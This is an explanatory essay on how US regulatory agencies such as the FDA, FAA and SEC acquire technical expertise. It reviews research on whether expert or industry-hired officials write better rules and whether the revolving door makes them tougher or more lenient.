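# How technical expertise enters regulatory agencies and what is lost on the way

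## What must a regulator know, and how does the knowledge get in?

Legislatures give regulatory agencies the power to write and enforce detailed rules for an industry. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities markets, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft. Congress delegates this work largely because agencies have technical expertise that legislators lack. But when a technology changes quickly, most of the people who understand it work for the firms the agency regulates. The agency needs their knowledge but must still make the decision itself. An agency that relies too heavily on industry risks capture, which means drifting towards serving the industry instead of the public.

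FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) describes a hypothetical surgical robot with two sets of sensors that track its moving parts. The robot halts if the two sets of readings differ by more than a threshold in the software. The maker finds that the robot halts too often for no good reason and widens the threshold. The question is whether the changed robot needs a new review before it goes on sale. A 510(k) is a notice in which a maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

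The legal test for requiring a new 510(k) is whether the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or amounts to a major change in its intended use. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes read "major" and "significant" differently, so it offers four questions. The first two are whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity and whether it only returns the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared. If either is true, a note in the manufacturer's files is usually enough. The other two are whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm, or a safeguard against one, and whether it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. If either is true, the change usually needs a new 510(k).

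The robot needs one. Its maker's analysis found the wider threshold safe, but the threshold is itself a safeguard against uncontrolled movement. The maker works through these questions first, and the FDA may never see the answer unless an investigator asks for the records. An official who wanted to check it would have to know:

- what the FDA last cleared, since the comparison is with that version and not with last month's;
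- how the sensors and motors behave when a part fails, and what extra movement at the instrument's tip does inside a patient;
- whether the programmers built the code in separate modules, because a change to loosely structured code can have effects elsewhere;
- whether the maker's tests would have caught a problem, and how far to trust the engineers who ran them;
- how other makers set such thresholds now, and how often their robots halt for nothing.

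Failure statistics would not help much. Software fails systematically, so the FDA tells makers that traditional statistical methods cannot give the probability of a failure. Where nobody can estimate the overall chance of harm, the FDA advises makers to judge the risk only by how severe the harm would be.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Some of what the official needs is written down in the regulation, the cleared specification, test reports and technical standards. This knowledge is the easiest to transfer, though much of it is in the maker's own files.

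Some of what a regulator must know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, finds it even in one of the FAA's simpler tests, in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody has to decide whether the stress on a fan blade's leading edge matters more than the stress at its root, or than a twist that could knock one blade into the next. A faster bird is not necessarily a harsher test, because speed changes how much of the bird each blade slices off. The FAA chose 200 knots and argues that this speed produces the highest stresses at the critical point, but the Airline Pilots Association doubts it. Downer concludes that no rulebook definitively answers such questions, so regulators depend on the judgement of people who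 have worked closely with the machines.

Government officials have tacit knowledge of their own. Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, distinguishes scientific and technical training from the practical skill that officials acquire in public service, such as knowing which evidence is reliable and how to use procedure. Neither can replace the other, and even a brilliant engineer starts at an agency without the practical skill.

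Knowledge of what firms are doing now goes out of date fastest. The 2017 guidance, which the FDA still listed as final in June 2026, mostly concerns changes that a maker chooses to make. A device built on another company's generative AI model can also change because that company updates the model. The FDA took up this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants to hear how device makers should detect such updates. It also raised the idea of a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications. MedTech Dive reported that without something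 like this, neither the device maker nor the FDA may know how the underlying model works.

The FDA's earlier work on AI devices gives an idea of the pace. It began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The current guidance on planned changes, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025. It lets a maker describe future changes and how it will test them in one application, so it doesn't have to file again for each change. An engineer who left a device company for the FDA in 2019 would have been out of industry for six years when that guidance came out.

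### Seven routes into an agency

Knowledge can reach an agency through its career staff, the permanent employees who stay when governments change. It can come with detailees, people whom another employer lends to the agency for a fixed time and who usually go back (the British term is secondee), or with visiting scholars on similar terms. An agency can hire from industry. This is one half of the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between an agency and the firms it regulates or those firms' advisers. It can pay contractors, convene advisory committees, or collect data and run tests itself. And it can use delegation, in which a regulated firm's own employees check compliance on the agency's behalf. The terms vary from agency to agency, but typical ones look like this:

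| Route | Who pays the expert | How long the expert stays | What the expert can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career staff | The agency | Often most of a career | The agency's files, including what firms submit in confidence; the industry only from outside |
| Detailees and visiting scholars | Often the home employer, sometimes with repayment by the agency | Commonly a year or two | The agency's work from inside, within conflict-of-interest limits |
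| Hires from industry | The agency | Open-ended; some go back | The agency's files, plus a memory of the old firm as it was on the day they left |
| Contractors | A contracting firm, from agency funds | One contract or task | What the agency passes on |
| Advisory committees | A main employer elsewhere; the agency may add a fee or expenses | A few meeting days at a time | The papers for the meeting |
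| Delegation | The regulated firm | As long as the firm employs them and the agency accepts them | The product itself, every working day |
| The agency's own data and tests | The agency, which pays staff to run and read them | The data remain after the staff leave | Whatever the law or the firm lets the agency collect or test |

The firm pays the experts who see most of its product, and it is hard to design a system that avoids this. The FAA's delegates are the clearest case. Downer describes them as senior engineers, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, who help to build the aircraft they assess. In March 1980 the FAA's two main certification branches had about three delegates for each member of their own staff, and by 1992 they had eleven, long before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes brought scrutiny to the arrangement. Downer argues that the FAA copes by judging people instead of machines: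 it picks its delegates, trains them and decides whom to trust. Regulators elsewhere do much the same. A regulator who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence recalled that a single organisation could contain both teams fit for safety-critical work and teams "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

Career staff offer continuity. In Bednar's personnel records, which cover 261 agencies from 1998 to 2021, employees in policymaking jobs at the average agency had served 15.6 years and earned about $116,000 in 2020 dollars. An agency can lose that experience quickly. After the Bureau of Land Management announced in 2019 that it would move its headquarters from Washington to a small city in Colorado, the headquarters lost 34 percent of its employees with more than 25 years' service, and staff told reporters that policymaking slowed.

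People who come from industry bring fresher knowledge, but also loyalties or hopes of a job that may conflict with their duty to the agency. The usual precaution is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has moved between industry and an agency may not work on matters involving their former or new employer. The drawback is that those are often the matters the person knows best.

Contractors sometimes write the first draft of a proposed rule, including its legal text, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter told Federal News Network. The law still requires officials to make the policy decisions themselves, according to Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors*, though what that requirement means in practice is open to question.

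Advisory committees give an agency wide expertise for a very short time. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025, and the discussion paper followed nine months after the second meeting. Once an agency has access to a product, testing it in-house is the route that depends least on anyone's goodwill, but the agency needs staff who know what to test for. In-house testing is the main route for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to make rules.

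### From a first draft to a court challenge

Expertise matters only if it reaches the decision while the decision is still open. For a binding US rule the default procedure, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* and by Dudley, in *Engaging in Regulation*, runs as follows:

1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power to regulate and leaves details open.
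2. Agency staff work out the scope of the problem and write a draft.
3. If the rule is "significant", the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House budget office, which checks it against the president's policy and gathers the views of other agencies. For an economically significant rule the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs.
4. The agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days.
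5. Staff review the comments, revise the draft and send a significant rule back to OIRA.
6. The agency publishes the final rule with its answers to the comments. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.
7. Congress can overturn the rule by a joint resolution, and people whom it harms can sue. A court can vacate it if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory powers, violated a constitutional right or broke a required procedure.

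Lawyers use the term "notice and comment" for publishing a proposed rule, taking comments on it and answering them. Agencies can skip this process for good cause, such as an emergency. They often invite comments on these rules anyway, but *Federal Rulemaking*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that they do not always respond.

Court doctrine pushes agencies to have the main technical arguments early in rulemaking. In *It isn't Easy Being a Bureaucratic Expert*, Wagner (2020) explains that an agency must repeat notice and comment if it changes its proposal too much after the comments. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency therefore sometimes try to settle matters with regulated firms before publishing anything. An expert who first sees the rule at the comment stage may see it after the important choices have been made. Mistakes also last because, according to Harvard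 EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), undoing a final rule generally takes the same procedure as making it.

Much of what agencies decide never goes through these steps. The surgical robot involves four kinds of decision. The regulation with the "could significantly affect" test is a rule that binds every maker. The four questions are guidance, an agency's published view of how to comply, which is not legally binding and does not require notice and comment. If the maker files a new 510(k), the FDA conducts a product review of that device. If the maker should have filed and did not, it becomes an enforcement matter.

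Most studies of regulators' expertise measure product reviews and enforcement, which are convenient to count because there are many of them, they have dates and outcomes, and researchers can sometimes link them to a particular official. Major rules are fewer, and many people work on each. So a study finding that former industry employees approve products faster would not show whether they write better rules. The categories do overlap in practice, as when FDA reviewers made policy on software changes through their reviews of individual devices. Covington points out that the first advance plans for such changes appeared in FDA reviews as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised the plans and the agency wrote guidance.

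### What would count as better-informed?

A rule can rest on an accurate understanding of the technology and still be poor because the people who chose it had other goals. Wagner separates analysis from policy choice and asks only whether an agency can supply rigorous analysis. In that sense, a rule is better informed when the people who wrote it understood the technology as it stood, including what nobody yet knew. Researchers cannot observe this understanding directly, so they use proxies.

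Survival in court is an imperfect test of whether an agency knew enough, because judges see only the rules that somebody challenges, and a litigant can raise only objections that someone put to the agency during the comment period. In the studies of environmental and public-health rules that Wagner collects, industry groups were the only commenters on roughly half of the rules. A rule that defers uncritically to industry's analysis may survive because nobody with a reason to sue took part.

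The same imbalance distorts measures built on public comments, such as how many commenters find technical faults or how far the agency revises its text in response. One of Wagner's sources examined 40 less prominent rules at four agencies and found that businesses had sent 57 percent of the comments. Commenters face no penalty for misleading technical claims. An agency that settled the matter with firms beforehand will make few changes, whether or not it got the technology right. But Wagner thinks the process markedly improves the analysis where well-resourced opponents on several sides examine it closely, so comments are probably more informative about contested rules than about obscure ones.

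Withdrawn proposals are even harder to interpret. An agency may drop a proposal because its experts found a flaw or because a new president wants fewer rules. President Trump's "ten-for-one" policy for new regulations gives agencies a reason to drop rules that is unrelated to the rules' technical quality.

Some researchers grade the analysis itself, for instance by checking whether the agency considered alternatives and gave evidence for its estimates. This comes closer to the question, but a grader sees only the published document. Political appointees can alter a technical analysis before publication, and the government can usually keep any internal disagreement secret. Wagner notes that an outsider would have to repeat the whole analysis and search the literature for studies the agency left out to catch a skilful alteration.

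Bednar scores agencies on the skill and experience of their policymaking staff, and checks the scores by showing that they predict how long an agency takes to finish its rules. But speed is weak evidence of accuracy, and experienced officials can also use their knowledge of procedure to delay proposals they dislike.

The public cares about later accidents, but these are rare in well-run industries, happen years after the rule, and have many causes. Downer cites official figures on 163 major aircraft accidents between 1982 and 1991. Investigators identified a cause in 120 of them, and attributed 12.5 percent of those to the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 percent to human error. Even a large improvement in the rules on design would barely have changed the total. These attributions are also uncertain, because when a pilot misreads an automated system, an investigator can reasonably blame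 the pilot or the design.

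## Do more expert rule-writers produce better rules?

To find out whether expertise improves rules, researchers need to know who wrote them. US rules are published without an author's name, but agencies list an official the public can contact about each one in published proposals and in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned and pending rules. Researchers have traced rule-writers through personnel files, career histories and voter rolls.

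Agencies weigh relevant experience heavily when they assign rules, and agencies with stronger staffs finish more of the rules they start. But these studies measure whether an agency finished a rule, how long it took, how clearly it wrote the text and who objected, not whether experienced officials get the technology right more often.

### Who gets the assignment

*Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) links the officials in the Unified Agenda to personnel and voter registration records. Bellodi and colleagues (2025) presented detailed statistics with the same broad findings at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Their data at the time covered 35,657 rules and 14,848 regulators from 1997 to 2023.

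Here, an official counts as an expert on a new rule if they have already worked on the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that it would amend. The code collects the US government's rules in force and organizes them by subject into 50 titles, which divide into chapters and then into narrow parts. Title 12 is about banking, for example, and its Part 201 covers lending by the Federal Reserve Banks.

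For each rule, the researchers listed every regulator then serving in the same department and looked at who got the job. An official with no experience of the relevant part who did not share the president's party had about a 1 in 280 chance. Experience with the part added 6.8 percentage points, raising the chance to about 1 in 14. Sharing the president's party added only 0.04 points, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each official's chances across different rules. Among officials with experience, those who shared the president's party had a chance about 0.4 points higher.

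This is good evidence that agencies divide their work by subject, but weaker evidence that they pick the most capable person, since an official who handles Part 201 will probably get the next rule on Part 201 even if the last one went badly. The definition also captures familiarity with a regulation rather than with a technology. In the case of the surgical robot whose maker widened a safety threshold, an official who had twice amended the FDA's regulation on device changes would count as an expert on the next amendment, but an engineer who joined the FDA last month after ten years of building surgical robots would not.

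### When the official and the president disagree

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found large partisan swings among political appointees but none in the civil service. A civil servant may therefore share the president's party one year and not the next while working on the same rule.

Bellodi and colleagues use these switches to estimate the effects of political misalignment. To measure the effect on speed, they follow each rule month by month and compare it with rules that the same agency started at the same time. For comments and readability, they compare rules written by the same team of regulators under different presidents, so a permanent difference in skill between Democratic and Republican officials cannot explain the result. They identified the party affiliation of 56 percent of the regulators. Of these, 63 percent were Democrats, 21 percent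 Republicans and 16 percent independents.

| Outcome in the 2025 figures | Average | Difference if all of a rule's regulators are aligned with the president, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agency completes or withdraws the rule in a given month | 3.8 percent | 0.35 points higher |
| Length of White House (OIRA) review | 71 days | 7 to 14 days shorter |
| Share of public comments that oppose the proposal | 36 percent | 3.8 points lower |
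| Words per sentence in the amended regulation | 58 | 1.5 fewer |
| Chance that someone challenges a major rule in court | 25 percent | 7 to 9 points lower |

Most of these differences are modest. The readability result is statistically significant but is only about three hundredths of a standard deviation, and few readers would notice the difference between a 56-word sentence and a 58-word one. The difference in lawsuits is larger, and it grows to 27.5 points when the researchers hold the team constant. But that estimate comes from only 439 rules, and its confidence interval runs from about 9 to 46 points.

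It's hard to tell how much of this reflects the quality of the rules. OIRA's staff may object less to a draft by someone who likes the president's policy. Opposition in the comments could reflect a bad proposal or a well-organised campaign. Bellodi and colleagues acknowledge that aligned officials might finish sooner because they work harder or because they rush. They also point out that misaligned officials can check the president and dampen partisan swings in policy.

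Feinstein and Wood (2023) give a more favourable account of the delays. They find that agencies whose appointees and civil servants are further apart politically take longer but finalise just as large a share of their proposals. They interpret the extra time as caution, because it lets appointees hear from outside experts whom they trust politically. They also find that these divided agencies issue shorter final rules, while Bellodi and colleagues find that misaligned officials are more verbose. Both findings could be right, since a short rule can have long sentences.

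### What it would cost to use only allies

A president who wanted faster rules might conclude from these results that agencies should assign them only to political allies. Bellodi and colleagues calculate what that would cost in experience. Out of every 100 rules:

- 57 had at least one available regulator who was both an expert and an ally of the president;
- 18 had an available expert, but no expert who was an ally;
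- 25 had no available expert of any affiliation.

Using only allies would therefore remove the expert option from 18 of the 75 rules that had one, nearly a quarter.

This calculation treats an official who has worked on a part once the same as one who has worked on it twenty times. When each official's past assignments are counted, the policy would sacrifice some experience on 37 percent of rules. For about half of these, an ally would have relevant experience, but less than the most experienced colleague. By a rough estimate, the system would lose 36 percent of its expertise. The loss would probably shrink over time, because an ally who gets a rule as a novice would have some experience by the next one.

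According to the 2026 paper, agency leaders who must choose between expertise and political alignment usually choose expertise, often even for important rules. This is probably the study's best evidence that expertise is valuable, because leaders accept the drawbacks of misalignment to get it. But the evidence is indirect. The published estimates for speed, readability and lawsuits measure the effects of political alignment, controlling for experience, so they do not show how an expert's rule would have differed from a novice's. Leaders may also value experience for reasons other than accuracy. An official who knows Part 201 needs less supervision, knows which lawyers to call and can start drafting on the first day.

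### Experience from outside government

Liu (2024), in *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, compares officials' inside experience, meaning time in the federal government at any agency, with their outside experience, meaning work before joining the civil service or between periods in it. Liu expected officials to learn detailed procedure from inside experience, what organised interests want from outside experience, and more about policy from both. A long government career might also reduce an official's motivation.

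In data on rules from 1999 to 2023, only outside experience was associated with better results. Liu's model predicts that a little over 70 percent of the rules proposed by officials with no outside experience become final, compared with 80 to 90 percent for officials with the most outside experience in the data. Over the same range, the predicted likelihood of an unexpected disruption falls from around 10 percent to under 5 percent. Disruptions include extended comment periods, other delays to the timetable, and withdrawals of rules already issued.

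These figures compare the two ends of the range, so the difference between two typical officials would be smaller. A more serious problem is that managers choose who leads each rule. If they tend to give easy rules to people with outside experience, those people will finish more rules even if their experience doesn't help.

Liu addresses this by repeating the comparison with exact matching, which keeps only rules that have a counterpart with identical values on several recorded characteristics but a lead official from a different background. If people from outside government had received more rules of an easier recorded type, matching would remove that advantage. The main results held up.

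Matching cannot adjust for a characteristic that nobody recorded. Suppose two rules look identical in the database, but one requires what most firms already do and the other would force them to redesign their products. The manager who assigns the rules knows which will be harder, but the researcher cannot tell from the data. Agencies that attract mid-career hires may also be better run. Liu therefore describes the findings as non-causal and says that whether outside experience improves efficiency remains unanswered.

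Even if the effect is real, a higher completion rate in Liu's study may not mean better-informed rules. Someone who knows an industry could get more rules finished by spotting technical mistakes before the proposal comes out, but also by dropping any requirement that firms would fight. Outside experience is also broader than industry experience. Liu suggests recruiting from advocacy groups and state governments as well as companies, so studies of the revolving door are a better guide to the effect of industry hires.

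Liu counts federal experience in general, while Bellodi and colleagues count work on a specific part of the code. An official could have twenty years of federal experience without ever having worked on that part, so Liu's results are not necessarily evidence against assigning rules by past work.

### Teams and whole agencies

The contact person for a rule rarely knows everything that goes into it. For example, the research team for federal rules to protect sardine fisheries included people trained in biology, zoology, environmental science and economics, and lawyers still had to turn the proposals into law (Bednar 2025, *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*).

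Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, study how agencies organize the different types of personnel who work on a rule. In a hierarchical process, the office in charge of the subject writes most of the rule, and groups such as economists and lawyers approve it later. In a team-based process, those groups take part from the beginning. To measure how many types of personnel were closely involved, Carrigan and Mills looked up the offices and job titles of the contacts on economically significant rules that agencies sent to OIRA between 2007 and 2010.

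With each additional type, the time from the first OIRA submission to the final rule was more than 30 percent shorter. But courts were more likely to set aside at least part of a faster rule, by more than 7 percentage points when its timeline was one standard deviation shorter. A mediation test, which checks whether data fit a chain of effects, supported a path from broader teams to faster rules to more defeats in court.

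Lawyers and economists who review a draft late, and did not help write it, may catch mistakes that the team misses. But a mediation test can't rule out other explanations. For example, an urgent deadline might lead an agency both to assemble a broad team and to write a weaker rule. Faster rulemaking also doesn't always go with more trouble in court. Carrigan and Mills find that faster rules are more likely to lose in court, but Bellodi and colleagues find that aligned officials finish faster and attract fewer lawsuits.

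Bednar asks whether the overall strength of an agency's staff matters. His capacity scores combine five facts from federal personnel records:

- the number of employees in policymaking occupations;
- the share of them with a college degree;
- their average length of government service;
- their average salary;
- their share of the agency's white-collar workforce.

A statistical model weights each fact, much as exam designers give more weight to questions that separate strong students from weak ones. The scores average zero and run from −2.38 to 3.59. Independent commissions, over which the president has less formal control, average 0.41, and executive agencies average −0.07. The SEC scores relatively high, while the Department of Homeland Security, which had no central policy office until 2005, scores relatively low.

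Bednar tracks 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished about 64 percent before the term ended. Low-capacity agencies were less likely to finish, even after Bednar accounted for presidential control and priorities, and strong presidential control did not make up for weak staff. Presidents sometimes build up the agencies they want rules from, so capacity could look like a cause of rulemaking when it is partly a result. Bednar reduces this problem by measuring capacity before each president takes office.

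This is fairly persuasive evidence that staff help agencies finish their work, but it is less informative about technical knowledge. The education measure counts any college degree, so thirty robotics researchers and thirty lawyers on the same pay would change an agency's score by about the same amount. The SEC's high score therefore doesn't show that its staff understood trading algorithms. The scores also leave out detailees and contractors, and they don't account for workload. The office that runs the immigration courts scores well on policymaking even though it had a backlog of more than 3.7 million cases in February 2025.

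### Finished, readable and wrong

A rule can do well on every outcome in these studies and still be a bad rule. For example, the FDA might require every surgical robot to halt when its two sets of sensors differ by more than two millimetres. If the text was short and clear and most robots already met the limit, their makers would support the proposal, nobody would sue, and the rule would become final on schedule. But the limit would be too loose if an unintended movement of one millimetre can tear a blood vessel. A correct limit of half a millimetre might bring hostile comments, a year's delay and a lawsuit, and so do worse on nearly every measure.

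A rule can also pass through the process more easily because the officials who wrote it understate what they do not know. Wagner (2025) argues that US administrative law makes it harder, and sometimes impossible, for agency experts to do honest work on both the scientific facts and the remaining uncertainties. If that is right, an official with an excellent record of completing rules may be good at science, or at working within a system that discourages candour.

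*Presidential priorities, congressional control and quality* uses scores for the economic analysis that accompanies major regulations, instead of speed or completion. It examines "interim final" rules, which agencies put into effect without first taking public comments on a proposal. Hastily adopted interim final rules on homeland security under President George W. Bush, and on the Affordable Care Act under President Obama, had significantly poorer analysis. Both were signature priorities, and a study that measured only speed would have counted the rules as successes. Researchers could test much more directly whether experts write better rules by linking scores like these to the officials named in the Unified Agenda, and asking engineers to grade the technical claims while economists grade the costs.

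## Do people hired from industry regulate better or more leniently?

Liu's results on outside experience are not specific to people from industry, who are the main concern of critics of the revolving door. These critics think officials favour firms they used to work for or hope to join.

There is good evidence that officials in some jobs favour their former or future employers. Patent examiners grant more patents to law firms that later hire them, and SEC accountants miss more errors in accounts that their former employers audited. But some people who move between industry and government are tougher than their colleagues. Most of the evidence concerns individual cases and applications, not rules.

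### How a future job could change an official's behaviour

An official who expects to leave for industry might be lenient towards possible employers. Economists call this rent seeking, or a quid pro quo. It can happen without a deal or even a conversation, as long as officials believe that firms will hold strict regulation against them. If the theory is right, officials should be most lenient towards the firms most likely to hire them, especially in years when those firms are hiring.

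But firms may want former officials for their expertise. In that case, an ambitious official has reason to learn the regulations thoroughly and bring difficult cases, to build and demonstrate skill. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this the human capital hypothesis and trace it to a 1995 model by the economist Che. The hypothesis predicts tougher enforcement, particularly from officials who later join the firms that can make most use of their expertise.

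Officials could also gain by making rules complicated, because firms will pay more for a former official's help with a thousand pages of regulation than with one page. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call their version of this idea "regulatory schooling", and other researchers write of "bureaucratic capital". The theory predicts more and longer rules. It can also predict strict enforcement, since firms have little need for help with rules that the agency doesn't enforce. A finding that departing officials were tough is therefore evidence against leniency, but it doesn't show whether the public benefited.

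An official can have all of these motives at once, and might be strict with an industry in general while favouring the one firm they hope to join.

### Tough lawyers and generous patent examiners

To test the leniency explanation against the human capital explanation, deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 58 percent of the lawyers still worked at the SEC and 31 percent had left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. It did not count victories because 93 percent of the cases settled, and a settlement can range from full penalties to a near-complete retreat.

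Lawyers who left for law firms in general got much the same results as everyone else, apart from larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. A clearer difference appeared among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. The researchers scored each firm by the number of cases in their sample that it had defended. Latham & Watkins, for example, scored six. An increase of one in the score of a lawyer's next employer, roughly a move from the median to the 75th percentile, went with:

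- 28 percent higher damages;
- a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings;
- a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

The lawyers who left may have been more talented. For example, they were more likely to have Ivy League degrees. But the results held when the researchers controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving, and in any case the SEC benefited from these lawyers' tougher work while they were there. Tougher enforcement isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because prosecutors can also bring excessive charges.

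Some results are consistent with leniency. Moving next to a specialist firm was associated with fewer criminal proceedings for lawyers based in Washington, who had the best access to senior SEC officials, than for lawyers elsewhere. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending firms employed many of its former lawyers. Neither pattern appeared in the other two measures of toughness. Cases that ended in a lawyer's last year at the SEC were less likely to include a charge against the chief executive, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared early and late cases by the same 15 lawyers.

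A serious limitation of the study is that it leaves out investigations the SEC dropped, because the agency does not publish them. Never charging a company is the greatest favour an SEC lawyer could do for it. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of leniency in heavily publicised scandals, where the agency would find it hard to drop the matter and a lenient lawyer would have to ask for milder penalties instead. They found none. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, deHaan acknowledged that departing lawyers might also have picked the cases that were easiest to win. The study's average result could also conceal individual cases of leniency. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* notes that the SEC's inspector general identified matters, including some involving Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme, in which the revolving door appeared to help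 firms avoid SEC action.

The best evidence for leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' service typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million applications, mostly from 2001 to 2015, to the examiners who decided them and those examiners' later employers.

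They found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Their strictest test compared how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusted for each firm's usual success, so the result can't be explained by examiners who are generous to everybody or firms that always file good applications. Examiners also have little chance to choose easy work, because the office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit.

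An innocent explanation remains. An examiner might see excellent applications from one firm, approve them on their merits, and then apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several pieces of evidence against this:

- Examiners were also generous to firms near the one that hired them. Firms in the same ZIP code had a grant rate about 5 percentage points higher, even though the researchers had removed the actual employer from the data.
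- The favouritism was stronger in years when the private sector was hiring.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old college, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Patents granted to a future employer drew 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were weaker.

This is persuasive evidence that the prospect of a job affects decisions. The effect can occur without corrupt bargains, and Wollmann told Chicago Booth that examiners more likely learn from a workplace norm to keep their careers in mind. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that the office should restrict later employment, because the same prospect may attract better recruits and make them work harder, and they cannot weigh those benefits against the bias with their data.

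### Why the SEC and the patent office differ

Both studies follow officials into law firms, but one finds toughness and the other leniency. The difference probably has a lot to do with who benefits from a favour. A law firm that applies for a patent gains directly when the examiner grants it, and it may later hire that examiner. But deHaan and colleagues found no SEC lawyers who joined a firm they had litigated against. Leniency at the SEC would mostly have helped firms other than a lawyer's next employer, and it would have left the lawyer with a weaker record to show that employer.

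It also matters how much of a regulator's work future employers can see. An SEC lawyer's cases are in public court records. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's patent decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this check as mostly a rubber stamp. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that an examiner can still show skill while granting a patent, just as an academic referee can write a sophisticated account of a paper's weaknesses yet recommend publishing it.

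Kempf tracked 245 credit analysts at Moody's, a private company that rates the safety of debt. According to Chicago Booth, analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate when they rated the banks that later hired them. Those ratings were only a small part of their work. If regulators behave similarly, researchers will find diligence when they average over all regulators' decisions, but favouritism when they look only at decisions about future employers.

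### Moves into and out of bank supervision

*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that after the 2008 financial crisis some critics blamed the revolving door for distorting bank regulation in the banks' favour, while others saw it as a way to attract skilled staff. Lucca and colleagues compiled the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators between 1988 and 2013 and compared their moves with the intensity of enforcement in different states. Moves in both directions were more common when enforcement was intense, although more people entered regulation than left it. If banks mainly hired regulators as a reward for leniency, departures should instead be more common when enforcement is light.

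Lucca and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a quid pro quo and for regulatory schooling, since banks have a greater need for people who understand the rules when supervisors enforce them. But the study covers only where people worked and doesn't examine their decisions. Seru also told Chicago Booth that banks might be hiring away the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, though they may simply want good employees, and the agency loses a capable regulator in either case.

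Those losses have become more frequent. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The most educated regulators left soonest. PBS reported that the researchers consider this a bigger problem than the revolving door.

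The best-known figures on the FDA cover only careers. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, looked up 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the biopharmaceutical industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. HealthDay reported that eight others had left the FDA's parent department for jobs that Bien and Prasad could not trace, so the true number may be higher.

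In Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*, Prasad worries that the thought of a career in industry can "make you less likely to put your foot down", though he does not suspect overt collusion. His worry is plausible, but Bien and Prasad did not examine whether the 15 reviewers whom companies later hired had approved drugs more readily than their colleagues. The same career figures would also fit a group of unusually strict reviewers hired for their expertise.

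### What former officials do for their new employers

An agency can lose when an official leaves, even if the official behaved perfectly while in office. The SEC regularly reviews companies' financial filings and sends letters asking for explanations or corrections. Michael Shen and Samuel Tan studied these exchanges from 2005 to 2016, using data on 1,384 lawyers on the companies' side. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they report that companies represented by former SEC lawyers negotiated for longer and had about 32 percent lower odds of amending their filings.

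Companies with a history of litigation are more likely to hire former SEC lawyers, so Shen and Tan matched each exchange with the SEC that involved one to a similar exchange that did not. The results came mainly from lawyers who had recently left the SEC, which suggests that knowing the current staff helped. These lawyers may also have known which requests the SEC would drop if a company resisted.

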